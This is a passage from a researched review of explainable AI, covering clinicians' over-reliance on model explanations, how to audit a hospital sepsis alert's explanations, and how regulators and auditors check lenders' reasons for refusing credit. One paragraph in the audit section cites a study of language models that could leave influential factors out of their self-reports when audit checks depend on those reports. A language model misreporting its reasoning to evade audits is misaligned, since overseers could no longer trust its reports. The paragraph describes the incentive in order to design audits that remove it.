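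Selective publication may bias the counts further. The review included only peer-reviewed work, and researchers who find that a heatmap made no difference may never publish the result. The studies varied too much for Ud Din and colleagues to pool them or run the usual statistical checks for missing results. *AI Consilium* reports that publication bias remains a substantial risk in the 2026 evidence on clinicians assisted by language models.

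The safety row is the most relevant to whether trust is deserved, but it has only six assessments. Both positive results came from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

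Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists that fell outside their criteria because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, with or without numerical details, which agrees with Jabbour and colleagues' result.

An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found less consistent effects on trust. It included ten studies, all with at least a moderate risk of bias. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect varied with factors such as the type of explanation. Ten studies are too few to show a real conflict with the newer count of 24 out of 33. The positive results also relied heavily on clinicians' own reports. In one study, 70% of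 pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust.

One study in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review looked at how 41 doctors and pharmacists handled advice on chemotherapy prescriptions. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no better at spotting wrong recommendations.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

Results differ across experiments on which clinicians benefit from explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification benefited slightly more (a correlation of 0.2). The eye-tracking study found no such relationship. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an X-ray experiment with the opposite pattern, where annotations improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but not of radiologists.

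There is more agreement that experience helps people resist wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations made lay people defer more to the model, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

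These findings are compatible if junior doctors learn more from an annotation that correctly marks a fracture but are also less able to tell when the annotation is wrong. An experiment that used only correct advice would show the benefit but not the risk of following wrong advice.

### How to test whether an explanation helps

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether heatmaps help its doctors diagnose pneumonia. It should randomly assign doctors to see either the model's prediction alone or the same prediction with a heatmap. A third group working without the model would show whether the model itself is useful, but the hospital would still need the prediction-only group to isolate the effect of the heatmap. Each doctor should see each patient's case only once, to avoid the second-look problem in the melanoma studies.

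A study that compares the right groups also needs enough participants. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* compared all three conditions for detecting diabetic eye disease, but with only six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

The hospital also needs enough wrong predictions, and it should report results for right and wrong ones separately. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the overall change in accuracy is

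$$\Delta=(1-e)\,g-e\,h$$

where $e$ is the model's error rate, $g$ is the increase in how often doctors accept right predictions, and $h$ is the increase in how often they accept wrong ones. If heatmaps raise these by 4 and 10 points, overall accuracy rises by 2.6 points when the model is wrong 10% of the time and falls by 1.6 points when it is wrong 40% of the time. A hospital that knows $g$ and $h$ can insert the error rate for its own patients, whereas a single overall figure applies only to the mix of cases in the experiment.

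Measuring the effect on wrong predictions takes many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, each group must make about 385 decisions on wrong predictions, and more if decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, each group needs about 3,850 decisions in total. Planting errors until 30% of predictions are wrong reduces this to about 1,280. Chanda and colleagues' citation study recorded 736 decisions, but a physician who was right faced a wrong answer from CORA in only 48 of them.

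Doctors who notice many planted errors may become unusually suspicious. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Some errors should come with heatmaps that highlight the wrong place, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, and others with heatmaps that look normal. Some correct predictions should also have strange heatmaps, to test whether doctors reject good advice because of them.

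Time pressure is harder to reproduce. Jabbour and colleagues used a web survey, and Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. Its experiment instead gave doctors suggestions while they questioned a simulated patient. The same approach could test explanations by giving one group the suggestions alone and another the suggestions with reasons.

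Results from real clinics are few and conflicting. Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review took place in clinical settings with real or nearly real patient encounters. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. Another found a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres. Busy doctors may skip explanations, as some prescribers in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review said they did when explanations were long or repetitive. If so, both the benefits and the harms found in unhurried experiments could be smaller on a ward. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time to see whether they kept reading the explanations, and Ud Din and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether patients did better.

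## How an audit of explanations is carried out

An audit of explanations checks a particular system, usually so that someone can hold its provider or deployer to account. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes auditing in general as weighing evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the estimated risk reaches 20%, a nurse gets an alert that lists the three readings with the largest SHAP values. One patient's alert shows a risk of 34% and lists her blood lactate (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen), heart rate and temperature.

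### Fixing the claim and choosing the tests

The auditor first establishes what the list means and who it is for. Like the reasons on a refusal letter, the list could mean either that the alert depended on these readings or that they were enough to trigger it. The nurses want to know which readings to measure again before they call a doctor, so the hospital adopts the first meaning, that the alert would not have fired if these three readings had been less alarming.

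SHAP may be a poor way to support that claim. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. A past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a letter that gives two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it. A nurse looking for a faulty measurement could be misled in the same way.

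To test dependence, the auditor chooses replacement values for the three readings and reruns the model with them. For loan refusals, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line, because the letter explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. By the same reasoning, the hospital's auditor copies the three readings from a real patient who scored just under 20%. The example patient's risk falls from 34% to 17%, so the claim holds for her.

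### Setting pass marks before testing

The auditor writes down the pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose a lenient one afterwards. For each group of 60 alerts, they might be:

| Property | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Replace the three named readings | The alert stops in at least 58 cases |
| Comparison | Replace three unnamed readings at random | The alert stops in at most 12 cases |
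| Stability | Change every reading by its usual measurement error | At least two of the three reasons stay the same in 57 cases |
| Consistency | Retrain the model ten times on resampled records | None; the auditor reports how often the reasons recur |

Consistency has no pass mark because a retrained model's different reasons would not make these ones unfaithful.

The pass mark for faithfulness is strict. With a sample of 60 alerts, a claim that is true of only 90% of alerts would pass about 5% of the time, while a claim that is true of 97% would still fail about a quarter of the time. The only way to reduce both risks is to use a larger sample.

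In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) audited SHAP and LIME explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. The three original models ranked cases almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But for one of them, an XGBoost model, SHAP gave every input a value of zero in some cases where the model was almost certain. Ralinirina and colleagues conclude that near-perfect predictions do not guarantee trustworthy explanations.

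The study's scores would not have revealed this problem. To avoid dividing by zero, the study added a tiny constant to each value, which turns a blank explanation into one that weights all inputs equally. Two blank explanations then look identical and count as perfectly stable. XGBoost with SHAP received the highest stability score in the study, 0.978.

The faithfulness score has a different fault. According to the text, a high score means that replacing the top-ranked inputs noticeably changes the prediction, but the formula gives a high score when the prediction barely changes. For the original neural network, replacing LIME's top three inputs changed the prediction by about 2% on average, and replacing SHAP's changed it by about 16%. LIME still received the higher overall "Trust Score", 0.812 against 0.729.

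The formula also gives reason to doubt another of Ralinirina and colleagues' conclusions. For XGBoost, replacing three inputs changed the prediction as much as replacing 82 of the 83. They take this as a sign that the score had stopped distinguishing good explanations from bad ones, but it could also mean that the model relied almost entirely on those three inputs, in which case the rankings were good. The audit covered only 30 cases from a dataset of 253 records, too few to determine which interpretation is right.

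The hospital's auditor can guard against such errors by first running every test on explanations known to be wrong, such as one generated for another patient. The auditor can also set a separate pass mark for each property, so that high stability does not hide low faithfulness.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample of alerts would contain few patients from rare groups. If 2% of alerts concern patients on dialysis, a sample of 300 will include about six. Even if all six explanations pass, the true failure rate in that group could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The auditor therefore samples 60 dialysis patients separately. The auditor also samples 60 alerts with scores just above the 20% alert threshold, where a small error in one reading can determine whether the nurse receives an alert, 60 with middling scores, and 60 with scores above 60%.

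An auditor should also choose some checks without regard to what the explanation reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied language models that report how much each factor influenced their answers, when an auditor can check only some of those reports. If the choice of which factors to check depends on the report, a model can benefit from leaving a factor out. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes that incentive without increasing the total number of checks. The hospital's auditor might change the patient's recorded ethnicity or ward in some cases, even though no alert ever names either factor.

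### Running the tests and involving the nurses

Suppose the faithfulness claim holds for 59 of 60 alerts near the alert threshold, 58 of 60 in the middle group and 58 of 60 for dialysis patients, but only 37 of 60 with scores above 60%. Very ill patients have many abnormal readings, so replacing three of them often leaves the alert in place. The overall figure of 88% would not show how often the claim is false for the sickest patients.

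The auditor records a failure without changing the pass mark. The hospital can change the claim instead. For high scores, the alert could say that many readings are abnormal and list the largest contributors. The auditor then tests the new wording on new cases.

Tests with users come after the computed tests, so that nurses do not learn to rely on false reasons. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) also puts human validation last in its six-step audit. The hospital could run a randomised experiment like the one described earlier for heatmaps, include some alerts caused by a faulty reading, and count how often nurses find the fault with and without reasons. Rechecking the wrong reading counts as a failure, even if the nurse says the list is helpful.

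### Documenting the audit and repeating it

The audit report should let another auditor repeat the work. It should give the model version, the claim and the reasons for choosing it, the replacement values, the software settings, the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a random procedure repeatable) and every failed test. It should also state what the auditor was allowed to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing this.

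Any change to the model calls for a new audit, and so do smaller changes to how the hospital uses it. If the hospital lowered its alert line from 20% to 15%, the example patient's alert would still fire after the auditor replaced her three readings, since her risk falls only to 17%. The claim would then be false for her, even though the model had not changed.

### What each level of access allows

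Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor query the model and observe its outputs, from white-box access to its internal workings. Grey-box access reveals only some of the internals. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the provider built and deployed the model, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests. It is separate from the other levels, because an auditor can have it without being able to run the model. An outsider may have only the explanations that people received, which is less than black-box access.

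| Access | What the auditor of the sepsis score can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Compare the reasons given to similar patients and look for contradictions | Whether any named reading affected the score |
| Queries to the model | Replace readings and rerun the model, including readings the alert did not name | Whether the hospital's wards use the same model |
| The model's internals | Calculate attributions directly and compare the model file with the one in use | How the training data shaped the model |
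| Training data, code and logs | Retrain the model and compare past alerts with what the audited model produces | Whatever the provider did not record or hand over |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit is informative only if the auditor can at least query the model. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them insufficient for a rigorous audit. With a limited number of queries and no further assumptions, an auditor can find failures but cannot guarantee that there are none. They add that explanation methods that only query the model are often misleading, while access to the model's internals lets auditors use gradient-based methods and study components separately.

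Internal access matters most for large neural networks, whose components an auditor may want to study separately. For a sepsis score that uses a few dozen readings, an auditor can run the replacement tests with queries alone, and training data and logs would probably add more than the model's weights.

The access an audit needs is often divided between organisations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a company deploying someone else's model typically has the usage logs but not the weights or training data, while an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs. The hospital and its supplier would therefore have to cooperate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) likewise finds that no single party sees everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors' access to the most advanced general-purpose models still depends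 on the developer's discretion.

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk, including a remote interface that runs the auditor's analyses without letting anyone copy the weights, supervised work at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

### When the provider has a reason to mislead

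*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that access alone does not solve the problem. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, where the giver and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. A refused applicant might use the bank's explanation to show discrimination, so the bank has an incentive to give one she cannot contest.

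Bordt and colleagues argue that there is usually no single true reason for a complex model's decision, only different summaries of how the model behaves. The bank can therefore choose the explanation method, its settings and sometimes the reference data, and defend each choice without lying. Using a common type of model trained on German credit records, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. A dishonest provider can also manipulate some explanation methods to deceive an auditor.

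They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for holding such a provider to account. An examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. Where society will not give the deployer any discretion, the only solution they see is to forbid complex models and use interpretable ones.

Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative "to a degree". The hospital and the model's supplier both want to catch sepsis, but after a missed case the supplier might prefer an explanation in which the nurse's data entry was at fault.

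Their argument is strongest when nobody has specified what the explanation must claim. Shanklin and colleagues' analysis suggests the partial reply that many of the alternatives are no longer defensible once a regulator fixes the claim and the comparison. Testing decisions directly can show that a model discriminates, but an applicant cannot learn from it which entry in her file to check. Another reply is to limit the provider's choices and verify that it stayed within those limits.

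The simplest such safeguard is to recompute the explanation independently. The auditor runs the stated method on the model with the stated settings and compares the result with the explanation the nurse or applicant received. A mismatch reveals a software error or an undisclosed change.

The auditor should also keep some test cases secret. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied fairness audits in which the auditor judges a company's answers against prior knowledge of the task. They proved that if the company knows what the auditor will accept as honest, it can always give answers that look both honest and fair. They recommend that auditors collect their own labelled cases and keep them private. The hospital could hold back the records of some past patients for this purpose.

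### Selective counterfactuals

Counterfactuals give a provider particular freedom to choose which explanation to show, because a refused applicant may have many routes to approval. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking rule placed another one higher. In their example, a lender tells a woman that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have been accepted if she were a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have given her the one that changes only her gender.

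Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a provider that avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status in census records. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor detected the selection by rerunning the code. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases but eight in the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten randomly chosen cases would miss the problem 43% of the time.

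Detecting whether a provider has withheld anything is much harder without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran two searches under each of 100 matched settings, one that could change any feature and one that could not change the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so they scored better on that measure. An auditor therefore cannot infer from good quality scores that the provider withheld nothing.

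People who pool only their refusal letters can establish almost nothing unless the lender claims to use a simple model, such as a linear one, and no model of that kind could have produced all the letters.

Even with full access, an auditor who reproduces an explanation shows only that the stated procedure could have generated it. The provider may have run other procedures first and discarded the results.

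Hinns and colleagues therefore trust rules more than detection. They say the lender should commit to the search method, the ranking rule, the way it breaks ties, the random seeds and the amount of computation before anyone applies. They want each sector to agree on standards, so that lenders do not each write their own. For example, a rule might require the counterfactual with the fewest changes and break ties by choosing the one with the smallest change in income.

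An auditor who suspects sex discrimination can also change the applicant's recorded sex and rerun the model, instead of relying on the lender's counterfactuals. This test would miss discrimination by a model that infers sex from other inputs.

### Proving that the stated method was run

An applicant cannot recompute her explanation if the model is secret. In response to Bordt and colleagues, *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cryptographic system that lets her check the explanation without seeing the model.

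1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model, a string of characters that hides the model's weights but prevents the bank from switching to different ones later.
2. The applicant sends her data and a random number.
3. The bank combines her number with one of its own to generate the random cases that LIME needs, so neither side controls them.
4. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct without revealing the weights.
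5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, two of them about credit. For small neural networks and standard LIME, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to create a proof, and the applicant needed 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that first searches for the nearest case with a different decision took nearly five minutes. These requirements are modest, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the other models tested were forests of five or six decision trees. A hospital's model might be much larger, though an auditor could wait longer for a proof than a nurse could.

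The proof shows that the bank ran the stated method, with the stated settings, on the model it committed to. It does not show that LIME describes that model faithfully, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect against a provider that trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations. A bank that chooses its own settings could also commit to settings that favor it, so the proof is most useful when a regulator has already fixed them.

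### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that providers state what a reader may conclude from an explanation. Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg co-wrote both this proposal and the 2022 critique. The example card concerns a loan refused by a decision tree trained on German records, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

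| What the card tells the applicant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| You were refused because you have no savings. Open a savings account and save 100 DM. | The model approves this one altered application. |
| This stays valid if you save more and do not open a checking account. Your housing and other credits do not matter. | The model approves every application within these limits, provided nothing else changes. |
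| Changes in your job, number of dependants or other details may alter the decision. | Nothing. The line marks where the guarantee ends. |
| Similar applicants under 26.5, with no checking account and less than 100 DM saved, are refused for the same reason. | The model refuses everyone in this group and would approve each of them after the same change. |

Without the second line, the applicant could not be sure that saving 200 DM would also work. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in the strict sense of their earlier work, if it holds neither for small changes to the suggested application nor for similar applicants. Either kind of stability makes it informative. The stable region may still be too small to be useful, but the card shows its size.

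The card also gives an auditor a definite claim to test, since a single refusal within the limits on the second line would prove it false. The condition about checking accounts is odd enough that the auditor might ask the bank why its model works that way. However, the card describes only the current model, so its advice would be dependable only if the bank honoured it after an update.

A second card, for doctors, adds a check to SHAP values. For the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, it plots the SHAP values for age and the smallest and largest changes in prediction when the software varies each patient's age. In one example, the SHAP values rose with age, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the software raised her age. The range of changes was wide, a sign that the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. Günther and colleagues accept that some explanations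 will remain unusable and intend the card to show which ones.

### What a passed audit does not prove

Even if all 60 explanations in a group pass, up to about 5% of that group's explanations could be false, at the 95% confidence level. In a hospital with 2,000 such alerts a month, that would be up to about 100 false explanations a month, and the nurses could not tell which ones were false.

Popoola and Sheppard stress that fair explanations do not make a model fair. Explanations of the sepsis score could be equally faithful for men and women even if the model misses more cases among women. An audit of the alerts would not reveal this, because a missed case produces no alert and so no explanation to check. The hospital has to look for missed cases in its records of who later developed sepsis.

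## Evidence from lending: checking the reasons given for refusal

An auditor needs a definite claim to test, and US credit law partly provides one. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, lenders have had to send an adverse action notice when they refuse credit, worsen its terms or decline to raise a limit. The notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

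### What the notice must contain

Regulation B implements the act. According to Shanklin and colleagues, its official interpretation requires the stated reasons to accurately describe what the lender considered or scored. A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored and may not omit a principal one, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, add that the rules discourage listing more than four reasons.

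The interpretation does not prescribe a way to pick the principal reasons. Accepted methods include finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

Congress wanted the notices to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain a refusal are less likely to base it on race or sex. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct errors in their records. The reasons must be accurate to serve either purpose, and to serve the second they must also be ones an applicant can use.

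### The rules as they stand in 2026

Lenders now have less federal guidance on machine learning, but they still have to give accurate reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that this duty applied in full to decisions by complex algorithms. In the first, it also reminded lenders to validate any post-hoc method they used to find reasons, but didn't specify how. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. In April 2026, a final rule removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects. Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule left in place the notice requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race.

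Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the risk that a flawed or misused model causes losses or bad decisions. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the guidance that had applied since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. Blattner and Spiess had cited that guide to explain why developers must show that each relationship in a credit model makes intuitive sense.

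The new guidance is advisory. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones. It would therefore apply to a conventional machine-learning model that scores applicants, but apparently not to a language model that writes their refusal letters.

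### Testing reasons without a known right answer

By 2023, lenders were using machine-learning models to decide hundreds of thousands of US credit applications a week, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with Blattner and Spiess at Stanford to test whether software could identify why these models refused applications. They published their evaluation in 2022 and updated it in 2023.

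The researchers used real credit bureau records to train four models that predict credit card default. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used 652. They selected 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, and treated them as refused. Five of the seven vendors in the wider evaluation supplied reasons for these refusals. The researchers added four versions of open-source tools. Each tool named four inputs per applicant.

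Nobody knew which four inputs were correct, so Blattner and Spiess devised two tests. For each refused applicant, the first test finds another applicant who closely matches them on the four named inputs and checks whether the model would accept that person. If it often would, something other than the named inputs must have affected the refusals. The second test changes the named inputs, where possible in the applicant's favour, and measures how far the predicted risk falls. Blattner and Spiess also ran both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

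The table shows average results for the two models with 652 inputs and for the logistic regression. The SHAP row covers the four tools that named the inputs with the largest risk-raising SHAP values.

| Inputs chosen by | 652 inputs: matched applicants accepted | 652 inputs: change in risk, in percentage points | Logistic regression: matched applicants accepted | Logistic regression: change in risk, in percentage points |
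|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | −4 | 9% | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 18% | −12 |
| Chance | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

On the larger models, SHAP clearly did better than chance, but LIME hardly did. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the first test and LIME on the second, so the ranking again depended on the test. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME suits this model because LIME relies on linear approximations.

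Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, which can list an input that helped the applicant as a reason for refusing her. On the larger models, up to 24% of these tools' matched applicants were acceptable, compared with at most 6% for the four tools in the table. A lender with good attributions can therefore still give poor reasons if it picks the top four by absolute size.

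Beating chance is easy when most of the 652 inputs have little effect on any one applicant. Blattner and Spiess therefore added a second benchmark, changing the four inputs most closely correlated with the ones a tool named. On the larger models, the four SHAP tools always beat this benchmark, while the LIME tools did so only 56% of the time.

The second test is better evidence that the model used the named inputs. In the first, applicants who match on those inputs will also tend to match on anything correlated with them, so the test cannot show which inputs the model used. The first test also counts a matched applicant with a 15% risk as refused, even if the original applicant's risk was 60%. But in the second test, changing the four inputs SHAP named got only 13% of applicants accepted by the larger models, partly because each of several hundred inputs contributes so little. Blattner and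 Spiess acknowledge that they can rank tools against one another and against benchmarks, but cannot confirm that any tool found the most important inputs.

### How often the tools gave the same reasons

The researchers measured consistency by counting how many of the four named inputs two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. Pairs of the four SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 inputs for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the larger models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

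In some of these disagreements, the tools had picked near-duplicate inputs, such as two measures of monthly card balances. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, the SHAP tools' agreement on the larger models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. Agreement between the LIME tools also rose, from 0.3 to 1.5, even though those tools had performed poorly. Broad categories make any two lists look more alike. Since refusal letters also use broad categories, two tools could produce similar letters even when they pick quite different inputs.

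The researchers also asked vendors for changes that could get each applicant accepted within a year. On average, the proposed changes worked for 36% of applicants with the XGBoost model and 27% with the larger neural network. One vendor reached 98% on XGBoost, but only by proposing an average of 235 changes per person. For more than a third of applicants with these two models, a vendor's proposed changes involved none of the inputs it had given as reasons for the refusal. A lender may therefore need a different list for a letter meant to advise the applicant than for one meant to explain the decision.

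### From a score to a short list

Later research has looked more closely at how a lender turns a score into a few reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from the US bank Wells Fargo. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed the procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it.

The procedure is a relative of SHAP called Baseline Shapley. It compares the refused applicant with one approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among the factors. With two factors, the share of the first is

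$$E_1=\tfrac12\Big\{\big[f(D_1,D_2)-f(A_1,D_2)\big]+\big[f(D_1,A_2)-f(A_1,A_2)\big]\Big\}$$

where $D$ stands for the declined applicant's values, $A$ for the approved profile's values, and $f$ for the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). The first bracket is the effect of factor 1 when factor 2 has the declined applicant's value, and the second is its effect when factor 2 has the approved value. With more factors, the procedure averages over every order of switching them. The lender then names the factors with the largest shares.

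Credit files contain many overlapping measures, so Nair and colleagues group them first. In one of their simulated cases, an applicant had an 86% risk of default. Taken separately, the two largest contributors were the number of accounts recently past due (31% of the difference) and the total amount past due (29%), so a letter with two reasons would have listed the same problem twice. After grouping, late payments accounted for 76% and the age of the applicant's credit history for 30%, so the letter would list two distinct reasons. These shares add up to more than 100% because other factors made small contributions in the applicant's favour.

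### When the largest shares are not the best things to fix

Shanklin and colleagues' example of the short credit history and heavy card use shows a weakness in this procedure. Those two factors add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together, but averaging over the orders gives each of them 2 points.

| Factor | Share of the score difference | Fall in score if the applicant corrects only this factor |
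|---|---|---|
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy card use | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting both would lower the score by 5.5 points, while correcting delinquency and card use would lower it by 7.

Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. Suppose a different model adds 4 points if at least one of the two factors is present. Correcting only one would change nothing, so the ranking would give neither any weight, although together they account for all 4 points. Baseline Shapley would again give each factor 2 points, so these shares don't show whether the applicant needs to correct one factor or both.

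A faithfulness test may not expose the problem. Shanklin and colleagues use their general formula for such tests to show that choosing the factors with the largest shares is equivalent to maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. A lender that checked its refusal letters with that version would always find that it had picked the best possible reasons, because the test and the procedure rank factors the same way.

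Regulation B does not settle which ranking is right. Shanklin and colleagues accept that dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, but argue that a lender must still justify using the result to decide what to tell applicants. The case for a different ranking is strongest when an applicant's record may contain errors, because she can dispute a wrong entry immediately but cannot quickly lengthen her credit history.

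### How the comparison applicant changes the reasons

The reasons also depend on the profile the lender compares the applicant with. In Nair and colleagues' illustration, the lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 25%, but the approved profile, built from the 75th percentile of each variable, has a risk of only 1.6%. Differences from such a profile explain why the applicant is not an excellent customer, which may not be why she missed the cut-off. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a profile close to the cut-off. Nair and colleagues' method allows this, but they warn that a profile that varies with each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

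The choice of comparison group matters even among people close to the cut-off. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed. They chose the 50 either at random or because the model treated their records as most similar to the applicant's. Switching between these methods gave 32% of refused applicants a different leading reason. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula did so for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

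One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account, used 53% of her card limit and had a credit history of more than 24 years. Contributions are in log-odds, and positive numbers count against her.

| | 50 chosen at random | 50 most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use in the comparison group | 53% | 27% |
| Share of the group with a late payment | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
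| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total difference in score | 1.76 | 1.75 |

A letter giving two reasons would list late payments and the length of her credit history using the random group, but card borrowing and late payments using the similar group. The total difference is almost the same, and both lists describe the same model correctly.

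Someone with a 24-year credit history would probably think the second reason in the first letter was a mistake. It appears because Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately built a model in which a short history lowers the risk of people who use much of their limit. They also chose this applicant because her reasons changed the most, so she is not typical.

They let the lender choose the comparison group. For this applicant, the similar group seems more useful, because she can pay down a card but cannot undo a late payment. But if the late payment were an error, the first letter would point her to it more clearly. An auditor should ask the lender to choose its group in advance, since otherwise the lender could pick whichever gave the less awkward reasons.

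### What the evidence leaves out about real letters

FinRegLab's evaluation covered only the first step in producing a notice, in which a tool identifies the inputs. The lender then has to translate those inputs into reason codes, the standard phrases that appear in the notice. Blattner and Spiess could not test this translation because the data provider had masked the names of some inputs and few of the vendors offered it. Their models had also been through much less testing and revision than a lender's own.

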